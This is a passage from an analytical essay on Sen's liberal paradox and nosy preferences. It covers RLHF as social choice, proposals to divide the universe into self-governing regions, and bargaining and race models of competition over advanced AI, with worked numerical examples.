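However, the outcome can be arbitrary. In Blau's example, the rights put *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*, but nothing determines how *x* compares with *z*. Suzumura counts thirteen consistent ways to complete the ranking. If A is the liberal and uses one of them, society chooses *x*, A's second choice and B's last. If B is the liberal and uses another, society chooses *z*, B's second choice and A's last.

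The proposal also has a drawback in the original example. Prude and Lewd both prefer *p* to *l*, so respecting their rights leaves both less satisfied than they could be. Someone who thinks only preferences matter will find this perverse. Sen answers that knowing what people want is not enough to decide the matter, and that their reasons count too. This is harder to accept because it isn't always clear which reasons are nosy. Aster might say that it wants to hold the bullfights itself because its rules would spare the bulls some pain, which is not a bad motive.

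Suzumura also considers limiting the rights instead of the unanimity condition, so that a person's preference about their own affairs prevails unless the alternative is at least as good for whoever would be worst off. He proves that these limited rights are compatible with the Pareto condition. Suppose that B, in Blau's example, is disabled and worse off than A in every state. Because B is better off in *y* than in *x*, A loses the final say between them, and society chooses *y*.

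This rewards people whose nosy preferences make them miserable. If Pavel is so distressed by Ruth's steak that he is the worst-off person in the universe, and would be less distressed if she stopped, Ruth loses the right to eat it. To avoid this, the comparison would have to leave out distress about other people's lives, which brings back the question of which preferences to count.

### Whose affair is it?

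As Suzumura points out, Sen's formal condition does not require the protected pairs to concern private matters. It would be satisfied if Prude decided whether Lewd reads and Lewd decided whether Prude reads. The theorem would still hold, but few people would call the result a conflict with liberty.

Even people who all believe in private rights may disagree about where those rights apply. Hun Chung's *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World* (2018) extends the theory to people who perceive the same social state differently, as well as ranking states differently. Its results imply that as perspectives become more diverse, it can quickly become impossible to make a social choice consistent with everyone's basic rights.

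Ruth and Pavel illustrate how such a disagreement might start. If two states differ only in whether Ruth eats steak for dinner, she considers the difference private, but Pavel does not, because a cow is killed in one of them. He could sincerely support everyone's right to run their own life and still deny that this right covers eating steak. Sen's suggestion that people withhold their nosy preferences would not persuade him, because he does not think his preference about her dinner is nosy.

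### How often the conflict arises

Sen noted in 1970 that the conflict arises only for particular combinations of preferences. In the example with one book, each man can rank the three states in six ways, ignoring ties, which gives 36 combinations. Only two produce a cycle. One is Sen's, and the other reverses the men's roles. For four states and two people whose rights don't overlap, Blau found that only 4 of 5,625 combinations (ties included) cause a conflict, and that both people are meddlers in all four.

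Blau expected conflicts to become rarer as the number of people grew. Dougherty and Edward, in *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, tested this by simulation and found the opposite. In their first experiment, a computer placed 50 options and each person's ideal outcome at random in a square, and each person preferred options closer to their ideal. The computer then gave each person the final say over some randomly chosen pairs of options. The table shows how often these rights and the unanimous preferences were inconsistent.

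| People | 1 pair each | 10 pairs each | 20 pairs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5% | 67.6% | 94.7% |
| 41 | 27.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 70.3% | 100% | 100% |

Unanimity has little to do with these conflicts in the larger groups. On average, three people agreed on about 432 of the 1,225 pairs of options, but 41 people agreed on fewer than four. As Dougherty and Edward explain, the conflicts in large groups come mainly from rights that clash with each other, which is Gibbard's problem more than Sen's. These clashes are also partly a result of the design, because the computer assigned rights over random pairs, and most random pairs are not anybody's private business.

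In another of their experiments, three people each had the final say over a private matter, whether they slept on their back or their belly. This gives eight possible states, and the computer treated every ranking of the eight as equally likely. The rights conflicted with unanimous preferences in 66.6% of trials.

Random rankings are a poor model of people, though. Each person compares sleeping on their back with sleeping on their belly in four situations, one for each way the other two might sleep. If every ranking is equally likely, only one simulated person in eight will prefer the same position in all four, and the other seven will sometimes switch because of how somebody else sleeps. Most real people don't switch for that reason, and if nobody did, the rights could not conflict.

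The simulations show that conflicts are common among all conceivable preferences, but they are weak evidence of how common conflicts are among actual ones. The evidence on actual preferences doesn't settle this either. Most of the choice architects in Cologne restricted a stranger when they gave up nothing by doing so, which doesn't show that they cared more about the stranger's choice than about their own, as a meddler in Blau's sense would.

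### Training AI on human feedback

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers use its predictions as a reward in training. If the people disagree, training must combine their preferences. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treats the people giving feedback as voters and the model's outputs as the options, and applies Sen's theorem.

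Mishra assumes that each rater has some private ethical preferences, for example about which racial or gender stereotypes an AI should avoid. He concludes that a democratic form of RLHF can respect the private preferences of at most one rater, so it cannot align an AI with everyone. He argues that developers should instead build models for narrower groups of users.

Sen's theorem rules out only a method that works for every possible set of rankings, so a particular group of raters may face no conflict. A method could also protect many raters' private preferences if it sometimes overrode a unanimous preference, as Sen recommended.

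Mishra's example does not produce a conflict. Two raters consider three outputs: that a political party is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that its agenda is too complicated to say (3). Rater A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. The rights Mishra assigns put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, so output 2 is best. A cycle would require both raters to prefer 1 to 2, but B prefers 2 to 1. It is also unclear why a statement about a political party, which the model might make to millions of people, should be one rater's private affair.

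The theorem shows that any training method that always produces a best answer must fail one of Sen's conditions for some set of raters. Ordinary RLHF fairly clearly fails the condition that protects individual rights. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the standard method in the ideal case ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting system that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. If Prude and Lewd were the voters, *p* would get 3 points, *n* would get 2 and *l* would get 1. The Borda count would therefore rank *p* first, which matches their unanimous preference for *p* over *l* but violates Prude's right not to read the book.

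Later research has mostly pursued a different problem, which Mishra also raised. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any rule for combining rankings of three or more options must violate at least one of a short list of reasonable conditions, unless it lets one person dictate the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) cites Mishra for applying Arrow's theorem to RLHF, and argues that developers should draw on what is known about voting methods. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* reports a 2025 result on majority cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Under general assumptions about preferences, the probability that at least one such cycle exists approaches 1 as the number of raters grows.

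Other researchers have tried to build better rules. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a 2024 approach that adapts a voting rule to guarantee that it meets conditions that training can otherwise violate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several alternatives to ordinary RLHF, including personalization, which trains different models for different users, but notes that some of this work is far from settled practice.

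Personalization would solve the problem for users who care only about their own assistant. Ruth's assistant could give her steak recipes while Pavel's gave him lentil recipes. But a social state includes what every assistant tells every user, and Pavel has preferences about what Ruth's tells her. Giving them separate assistants is like giving Prude and Lewd each a copy of the book. Sen's conflict arises again if both users care more about what the other's assistant says than about what their own says.

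## Would giving each party its own region satisfy these preferences?

An old proposal for people who cannot agree on how to live is to let them live apart, and separate assistants are a small version of it. For Ruth and Pavel, this would mean dividing all the reachable galaxies into regions, some run by Ruth's allies and others by Pavel's. Nobody could interfere in a region that wasn't theirs. With a million galaxies, both sides would have enough room.

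### Rights that remove options

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave this proposal its best-known theoretical basis in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which includes a reply to Sen. In Nozick's view, people exercise their rights first, which settles some facts about the world, and society then chooses among the possibilities that remain. He rejected the idea, used in Sen's proof, that a person's right determines how society ranks two states. Mezzetti (1987), in *Paretian Efficiency, Rawlsian Justice and the Nozick Theory of Rights*, quotes Nozick's view that rights "do not determine a social ordering".

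Suppose Ruth and Pavel each decide whether people may eat meat in their own galaxy, and must decide together whether to build a radio beacon between the two. Of the eight possible states, Ruth rules out four by allowing meat in her galaxy, and Pavel rules out two more by banning it in his. The remaining two differ only in whether there is a beacon, so that is all society has to decide. Society doesn't have to rank the meat rules in either galaxy, so Sen's cycle cannot arise.

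The economist Robert Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, also argues that Sen's theorem rests on a "misleading characterization of liberty". On this alternative view, people have liberty when they can choose within their own sphere, whatever outcome results. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, illustrate the difference with two people, here again called Ann and Ben, who each own a white shirt and a blue one. Ann wants their shirts to match, and Ben wants them to differ. Neither knows what the other wants, so each chooses the shirt whose worst result is less bad. Ann's worst result is to wear blue while Ben wears white, and Ben's is for both to wear blue, so both wear white.

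Ben would rather have worn blue, given what Ann wore. If he has a right in Sen's sense over those two states, the outcome violates it. But Ben chose his own shirt and nobody stopped him, so it would be odd to say he lacked the right to choose it. Pattanaik and Xu describe an alternative that Nozick and Sugden helped develop. It defines rights by the actions each person may and may not take. A right to choose one's religion, for example, lets a person practise any religion and forbids others to punish them for it.

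Pattanaik and Xu criticize this approach because a list of permitted actions leaves out people's motives. An employer, for example, may dismiss a worker for many reasons, but not because she is a Muslim. Regions would have the same problem. If Pavel's region stops trading with Ruth's, it may be choosing its own trading partners or punishing her for eating steak. A rule against interference would have to distinguish these motives, although the action is the same.

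### What a division leaves out

Dividing the galaxies settles who decides what happens in each one, but it does not ensure that people like the result. When Prude and Lewd each had a copy of the book and decided for themselves, each got 1 point, though another outcome would have given each of them 2. Mezzetti acknowledges that Nozick's scheme can produce such results. Nozick would accept them, because he judged an outcome by whether people had reached it through the right rules.

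Mezzetti also proves that this loss disappears when nobody has external preferences. If Ruth and Pavel cared only about their own galaxies and the beacon, each would already have their favourite arrangement at home. Only a change to the beacon, which they decide on together, could then make both better off. So a division works perfectly for people who don't mind what their neighbours do, but these people also have the least to disagree about.

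Giving each party its own region does much less for Pavel. In the earlier example, his total was about −996 when everyone else ate meat. If half of the million galaxies joined a region that banned meat, his total would rise to about −496, so the other region would still matter far more to him than anything he owns. If the people in his region were already vegetarians, the border would protect what he already had without raising his total.

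### Three kinds of utopian

Nozick then described a society in which people form communities, run them as they like and leave when they prefer another. He also distinguished three kinds of people with a vision of the ideal society, as Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*. Existential utopians are neutral about how other communities live. Missionary utopians want everyone to adopt their way of life, but only voluntarily. Imperialistic utopians are willing to impose theirs by force. The table shows what each kind would need before accepting a division of the universe.

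| Kind of utopian | What they want from other regions | What would make a division acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | To be left alone | Security |
| Missionary | Willing converts | Security and a chance to persuade |
| Imperialistic | Obedience | Being too weak to win, or finding a war too costly |

Bader points out that Nozick's rules forbid imperialistic behaviour but not imperialistic communities. A sect that wants to rule everyone can still have a region that its members would not exchange for any other. Two sects with rival gods can each have a region where everyone worships their god, but they cannot both have a universe where everyone does. Bader's argument for leaving out preferences about other communities rests on this difference. He argues that a world that is best for each person can only be based on preferences that can be satisfied for everyone at once, and that preferences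 about one's own community are the largest non-arbitrary set of this kind.

This argument, unlike Dworkin's, does not depend on a claim about treating people as equals. But it gives an imperialist no reason to want a world that is best for each person. Bader accepts that imperialists will oppose the framework, and that missionaries will not be fully satisfied with it, until everyone agrees with them. He also grants that any overall framework imposes its ideals on people who would have preferred a different framework.

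In Nozick's terms, Pavel is a missionary if he would only ever argue with Ruth, and an imperialist if he would send police to her kitchen. These categories describe the means people will use, not how much they care. A passionate missionary may be a safer neighbour than a half-hearted imperialist and still be far unhappier with dividing the universe into regions.

The libertarian writer Max Borders speculates in *Subversive Innovation* that most people who take an interest in politics are imperialistic utopians, citing what he calls anecdotal evidence from the state of the media. He probably overstates the problem. Someone who votes to force a strict law on their fellow citizens may have no wish to invade a country without one.

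### The Archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander worked out more of the practical rules in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his story a wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Conservatives, social justice activists and strict libertarians each sail off and write their own charter. A common government called UniGov then does a few things for all of them:

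- It defends every island against invasion, with an army to which all the islands contribute.
- It stops pollution from one island harming another.
- It lets each island decide how much information to receive from outside, so nobody may broadcast to people who want to be left alone.
- It gives a free ticket out to anyone who wants to leave, and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other islands.

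Alexander was trying to solve a problem with the liberal rule that people may do what they like unless they harm others. The rule is clear enough when harm means violence or theft. But people can claim that almost anything they dislike does indirect harm, for instance that gay marriage will spread disease or that religious schools will lead to hate crimes, and they can argue about such claims forever. On the islands, they can instead live among people who agree with them. This satisfies people who want to live in a virtuous community, unless they also want every other community to be virtuous.

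The rule about information is a problem for missionaries, because persuasion is the only method they allow themselves and any region could shut them out. Requiring every region to admit preachers would make the division easier for missionaries to accept, but harder for people who had moved away to escape preachers.

Alexander doubted that the plan was practical on Earth, partly because there is no empty frontier and partly because people rarely leave home over politics. Americans can easily move to a state whose policies they prefer, but few do. A universe of empty galaxies would supply the frontier but make leaving much harder. Someone born a billion light years from the nearest region they would like would need at least a billion years to get there, as measured by people in that region. A right to leave would be useful only if each region had others nearby with different rules.

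### Boundaries

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a moral case for a similar arrangement in his essay *Being Nicer than Clippy*. Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for nosy preferences about a space that properly belongs to someone else. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on paperclips and stack them in their backyards. He argues that a liberal should treat this as the sect's own business, like stamp collecting or Mormonism, even if the money could do more good elsewhere.

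Carlsmith then supposes that the sect grows rich by fair means and will end up with most of the universe, while everyone else keeps a secure and ample backyard. He thinks turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but he does not think it would justify the same response as an invasion. People may use force to defend themselves against an aggressor. They may compete for unclaimed galaxies with a rival who respects the basic rules, but they may not become aggressors themselves. He warns that the more differences in values people accept as grounds for force, the more they should expect either violence or uniformity.

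Carlsmith would extend this tolerance to peaceful AI systems with unusual values, at least if their interests matter morally. He does not claim that his norms are neutral or complete. In particular, he leaves open when something becomes somebody's property, which anyone dividing the universe would have to decide. Equal shares for each person would divide it very differently from equal shares for each party, and a party that could create new members quickly would strongly prefer equal shares for each person.

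### A false religion and a suffering mind

If the people of a region worship a god that everyone else believes to be false, but they joined as adults and can leave, then by Carlsmith's standards outsiders should let them be. A missionary might object that the worshippers are going to hell, which would be worse than any harm that governments normally prevent. But only someone who already shares the missionary's religion has a reason to believe this, and the worshippers may believe the same about the missionary. Alexander values religious freedom because it lets people live in peace without settling who is right first.

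The case is harder if the region can design its own citizens. In Nozick's initial thought experiment, people create worlds by imagining them, and a world counts as a utopia if none of its inhabitants would rather live in another world that they think would last. Bader explains that Nozick did not let people specify the inhabitants' preferences, because anyone could then create a utopia by imagining people who loved it. An advanced region might actually do this by creating minds that cannot doubt their god. None of them would ask to leave, but that would not be evidence that the region was good for them.

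A region might create digital minds and make them suffer for entertainment. Its owners could say that they are using their own computers on their own territory, but the minds never agreed to the division and cannot leave. Carlsmith compares them to children. Parents may not torture a child in their own living room with the blinds drawn, and he thinks the same limit should protect digital minds. Stopping the abuse would mean crossing the region's border to prevent a worse violation inside it. Sugden's *Rights: Why do they matter, and to whom?* (1993) examines Sen's criticism that the procedural view of rights refuses to make trade-offs of this kind.

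Someone who holds the procedural view can answer that if digital minds have rights, torturing them was never within the owners' sphere. That seems right, but the answer then depends on who has rights. Pavel would compare Ruth's cattle to the digital minds, while Ruth would compare the cattle to the paperclips. Asking which beings are conscious may not settle this. Carlsmith doubts that our concept of consciousness is sound enough for so much to depend on it, and imagines aliens who conclude that humans don't matter because our brains lack some feature the aliens consider essential.

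### A common minimum standard

One compromise is to let each region make its own rules as long as it meets a minimum standard that applies everywhere. In a hypothetical example, 100 parties are dividing the universe and hold the following views.

| Practice | Parties that want it banned everywhere | Parties that want to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Making minds suffer for entertainment | 97 | 1 |
| Raising animals for meat | 30 | 50 |
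| Worshipping the Sun | 8 | 5 |

If a ban needs the support of 90 parties, the standard forbids only the first practice and satisfies 97 of the 135 external preferences in the table. If a ban needs only 25 parties, the standard also forbids meat and satisfies 127, but 50 parties lose something they wanted to do at home. Neither count measures how strongly the parties feel, and the eight that object to Sun worship might care more about it than the other 92 care about anything.

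A common standard can satisfy the preferences it includes in a way that no division of territory can. For example, a ban that everyone obeys completely satisfies someone who wants no mind anywhere to suffer for entertainment. That person would gain little from a region of their own, and nothing if they have a pure threshold preference.

One of several candidates for the minimum comes from Nozick, who later wrote that a society should force people to follow only what he called the ethics of respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* describes this as a set of negative rights, which forbid people to do certain things to each other but do not require anyone to help. Under this standard, a party could not torture the inhabitants of its region, but it could fill a planet with wild animals and let them starve.

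In their work on Sen's theorem, Saari and Petron (2019) suggest a different limit: a person may decide something only if the choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. How strict this would be as a minimum standard depends heavily on whether distress counts as an externality. If it does, Pavel can stop Ruth from eating steak by being upset enough, and the missionary can stop the false religion. If it doesn't, the limit is close to the familiar rule against harming people.

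### Who would set the standard and inspect it?

Every party with an unmet preference would have reason to try to influence whoever wrote the standard. Arguments about indirect harm, which the islands were supposed to end, would start again over what the standard should prohibit. Pavel's allies would call meat a form of torture, and missionaries would call a heretical upbringing child abuse. Making the standard hard to change would limit these disputes but also preserve the founders' mistakes. If the founders had never thought of digital minds, those minds might have no protection.

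Enforcement is also dangerous. UniGov needs an army strong enough to defeat any island, so anyone who took control of UniGov could rule all the islands. An imperialist who accepted the division out of weakness might see seizing UniGov as a better opportunity than conquering the islands one at a time.

Inspectors would find an invasion fleet more easily than a suffering mind. Carlsmith expects that it may become possible to create suffering digital minds on a personal computer. To rule that out, inspectors might have to examine every computer in a region, which would leave its people little of the privacy that the division was meant to give them. Inspectors could not do this from far away, because from a million light years away they would see only what happened there a million years ago. They would have to live in the region, or the founders would have to build limits into its computers before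 anyone left. Either way, every party would have to trust a system it could not check for itself.

### Minding the fact or minding the news

Distance alone would satisfy some people. Suppose Nora cannot bear the sight or smell of meat. She would be content in a region without it, however much meat people ate elsewhere. Omar, however, is miserable whenever he believes that people somewhere are eating animals. For him, *R* in the earlier formula is the number of meat-eating galaxies he thinks exist, while for Pavel it is the number that actually exist.

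The Archipelago's rule about information would protect Nora from unwanted pictures of steak. It would help Omar less, because he could still believe that people elsewhere were eating meat. If he has no news from 1,000 galaxies and guesses that people eat meat in 60% of them, he may be as unhappy as if he knew that they did in 600. Ignorance would help him only if he stopped thinking about the subject or came to believe something false.

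Omar and Pavel may say the same things about meat. But Omar would welcome a convincing lie that it had been banned, while Pavel would reject the lie and prefer a real ban, even if he never heard about it.

The surveys described earlier do not separate the two attitudes. Some of the households that offered to pay for a clean coast in Alaska may have cared about the coast itself, and others may have wanted to avoid more bad news. If most people are like Omar, dividing the universe could satisfy them reasonably well, as long as they had other things to think about in their own region.

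Pavel would be suspicious of a region that sent no news, so he would want more contact and inspection than Nora or Omar. Distance might eventually stop him from fighting, because he could do nothing about galaxies he could no longer reach. But people there would still be eating animals, and he would know this when asked to agree to the division. To prevent this, he would have to act before the regions separated.

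## Why would holders of such preferences compete for control of advanced AI?

Pavel's best chance to influence every region comes before any settlers leave. If advanced AI builds the ships and runs the colonies, whoever controls it then could decide which rules the settlers take with them. Wealth alone would not give Pavel this power, because it buys only a share of the galaxies.

This argument assumes that AI could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others. If AI merely makes its owners rich, or if several actors get it at about the same time, winning the race gives Pavel a bigger share but no control over the rest. A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage.

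Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives reasons for and against thinking that advanced AI could let one country dominate the world. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. But several countries might accelerate together. Influence also depends on weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. New defences could therefore protect a poor country from a rich one. But if only one nuclear power could block missiles, it might conquer the world without getting any richer.

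### Five thousand units or a gamble

Under this assumption, Fin Moorhouse of Forethought models a choice facing the United States and China. Each holds 10 units of resources today and has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Alternatively, they can agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

Moorhouse gives both countries logarithmic utility (to base 10), so winning is worth 4 points and losing is worth 0. The gamble is worth 2 points on average, the same as 100 units for certain, and the deal offers fifty times as much. Moorhouse measures the benefit of a deal by its surplus, the amount left from the 10,000 units after each side gets just enough to be indifferent between accepting and gambling. Here each side needs 100, so the surplus is 9,800.

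With linear utility, the same gamble is worth 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 1, or 5,000.5 units. The deal is now worth half a unit less to each side than the gamble, so the surplus is −1. A deal becomes attractive only if the contest destroys resources. If fighting destroyed a tenth of the winner's 10,000 units, for example, the gamble would be worth 4,500.5 units to each side and the surplus would be 999.

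| One side's chance of winning | Surplus, logarithmic | Surplus, linear | Surplus, linear, if fighting destroys a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | −1 | 999 |
| 90% | 6,016 | −1 | 999 |
| 99% | 879 | −1 | 999 |

Moorhouse argues that countries with logarithmic utility should agree early, before they know who is ahead. If the odds are even today, but one side or the other will be a 90% favourite within a year, waiting shrinks the surplus from 9,800 to 6,016. With linear utility, the surplus is the same at any odds, so both sides lose nothing by waiting, provided they reach a deal before they fight.

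A deal is easier if only one side values resources linearly. At even odds, that side needs 5,000.5 of the 10,000 units to match the gamble and the other needs 100, which leaves a surplus of 4,899.5. The linear side would refuse an equal split but accept slightly more than half. It could demand much more, because its rival would rather take 101 units than gamble. If both sides had pure threshold preferences, no division would leave a surplus.

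### Why rational states fight

Even two linear sides should settle if fighting is costly. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states so often fail to do this. Suppose two states must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives each of them at least $31. Fearon calls the set of such splits the bargaining range, and considers three reasons why rational states might miss it:

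- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and may gain by exaggerating them. If both are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much.
- Commitment problems: a good deal exists, but one side would later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority could stop it.
- Indivisible prizes: some things are hard to share, such as a throne. Fearon finds this reason the least convincing, because states can usually add money or other issues to the bargain, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

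A linear preference about the whole universe narrows the bargaining range when the costs of war are small compared with the prize. If the prize were $1,000 and war still cost each side $20, war would be worth $480 to each. The range would run from $480 to $520, which is 4% of the prize instead of 40%. Slight overconfidence could then close the range, because if each side thought it had a 53% chance of winning, each would demand $510, more than half the prize. A party that cares far more about the universe than about its own comfort is in this position when war threatens mainly its comfort. Disliking what its rival would do raises the stakes further, as in the earlier calculation with 1 + *d*.

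A threshold preference violates Fearon's assumption that each side likes an even split at least as much as an even chance of getting everything. Fearon says leaders who would rather gamble are like compulsive gamblers, and he doubts that many have existed, though he mentions Hitler as a possible exception. He was thinking of leaders who want to keep their territory and power. Someone with a threshold preference might be cautious about everything else and still gamble for the whole universe, because the preference in effect makes the universe an indivisible prize.

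### Who would keep the promise?

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that rivals for an indivisible prize can still do better than war. War over such a prize is a lottery that also does damage, so both sides would be better off with the same lottery and no damage.

Suppose two actors with pure threshold preferences each value control of the whole universe at 1. One has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. Fighting is worth 0.48 to the stronger side and 0.32 to the weaker. If they instead draw lots at the same odds and the loser gives up its claim, the agreement is worth 0.6 to the stronger side and 0.4 to the weaker.

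But if the weaker side loses the draw, it gains nothing by keeping its promise, while fighting is still worth 0.32. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. By contrast, a country with logarithmic utility that has accepted 5,000 units could lose a lot by fighting. A peaceful agreement is still possible with threshold preferences, but it is especially hard to enforce.

Commitment problems also arise when power shifts quickly. Suppose two sides with linear preferences are equally strong, and war would again destroy a fifth of everything. Each side can expect 0.40 of everything from fighting now. One side then learns that its rival's new AI will raise the rival's chance of winning to 80% next year. The rival could then expect 0.64 from war and would accept no less in a deal, which would leave the first side with at most 0.36. If the first side cares about the long run,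 it does better to attack now, unless the rival can commit not to use its new strength. The same is true whenever the rival's chance of winning is expected to rise above 75%. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to AI and concludes that private information, and especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

Learning more about a rival can make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted. As it became more certain, it became less willing to satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". A government that discovered its rival would settle for nothing less than the whole universe might also become less willing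 to make concessions.

Moorhouse considers several ways to enforce a deal between great powers. The powers could grow at the same rate, so that neither could win by a single betrayal. Each could install AI systems that would punish its own government for breaking the deal, or they could jointly build an AI-controlled force to police both. Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not.

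Verification would be difficult because each side would have to check machines that the other had helped to build. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest that asked people to write deceptive software for an imaginary nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program seemed harmless but could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead. A state that used it could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

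### How enmity affects safety

Rivals can do great damage without fighting a war if they neglect safety to finish first. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, described earlier, how much teams neglect safety depends on their enmity, *e*. A team with an enmity of 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams, whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and *µ*, and no team knows any of them. If every team chooses the same safety level *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of finishing first. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*µ*. Finishing first instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the cut gains it *εse*/*µ*. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n*. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, so

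*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

If the formula gives a number above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the safety level. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. With *µ* still at 1, five teams would choose complete safety only if their enmity were 0.2 or less. A higher *µ* makes the race safer because skill matters more and cutting corners helps less.

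Armstrong and colleagues also found that information increases the danger. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams when *µ* is 1, calculated from their formulas.

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When both teams' capabilities are known, the leader cuts safety if the other team is close behind.

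Enmity in this model does not require dislike. A company that cares only about profit, and expects the winner to take the whole market, has an enmity near 1 even if it has no opinion about how its rival would use AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a windfall clause to the model, under which companies promise to share any enormous profits they later make. Receiving part of a rival's profits could make a company less desperate to win. But the money would do little for Pavel, because Ruth's allies would still decide what people could eat.

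### Later race models

Several later models also produce dangerous races, even though no developer in them cares how a rival would use its victory. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers must complete a number of steps to reach AI supremacy. Safe development adds a cost at each step. Unsafe developers avoid this cost and move faster, but risk a disaster that affects only themselves. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human players in a similar race. Their choices depended on their position and on what had happened earlier in the race, and unsafe development could persist even when it carried a substantial risk to the player. The players presumably did not care about their opponents' values, so competition alone can produce this behaviour.

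In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each country's utility is its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its rival's, where *ψ* is a "rivalry coefficient". The paper concludes that both countries will reduce their work on alignment (making AI do what people intend) to the minimum, because that work slows them down. Neither country controls the other's capability, so *ψ* does not directly affect how fast either wants to go, but it does affect how much they would gain by slowing down together. If *ψ* is 2 and each country adds 10 units of capability, each ends up 10 points worse off.

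Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would be in a country's own interest to stop developing superintelligence. Each of two countries either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much worse it is to lose. The cost of catastrophe, *C*, can be larger than 1. The model has four possible situations:

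- If catastrophe is costly enough, both countries pause whatever the other does.
- If they fear a rival's victory more than catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause.
- If one country is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

If losing is worth 1 − *W* and catastrophe is worth −*C*, enmity on Armstrong and colleagues' scale is *W*/(1 + *C*). For a country that gets nothing from a rival's victory (*W* = 1), enmity is 0.5 when *C* is 1 and 0.2 when *C* is 4. Fear of catastrophe can therefore offset a strong wish to win. But because *W* cannot exceed 1, the model leaves out countries that consider a rival's victory worse than nothing, as Pavel might. *W* also combines hostility with the military advantage of winning and the benefits that spill over to the loser, so we can't tell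 from a high value why a country wants to win.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed speed. Each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Whenever the leading company's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies race if this risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible.

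For example, suppose both companies' profits grow by 4% a year if they race and by 2% if they keep pace with safety research. If the yearly risk of disaster is the same whenever AI is ahead of safety research, they do better by both keeping pace once that risk exceeds about 2%. Each may still be tempted to race alone and take business from the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, knowing a rival's capability made the race more dangerous. The results probably differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can keep responding to each other.

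*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing gives safety researchers less help from AI. If development goes twice as fast, researchers can use each generation of AI for only half as long before a more capable one replaces it.

### Values, security and profit

Some real statements seem to express a preference about everyone's AI. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading open models "founded on American values". Anyone in the world can download an open model, so this goal extends beyond the AI that Americans use. OpenAI's proposals for the plan described a contest in which "American-led AI built on democratic principles" should prevail over authoritarian AI from China. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services in mainland China to uphold core socialist values. These rules show how China's government wants to run its own region, but they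 are little evidence of what it wants elsewhere.

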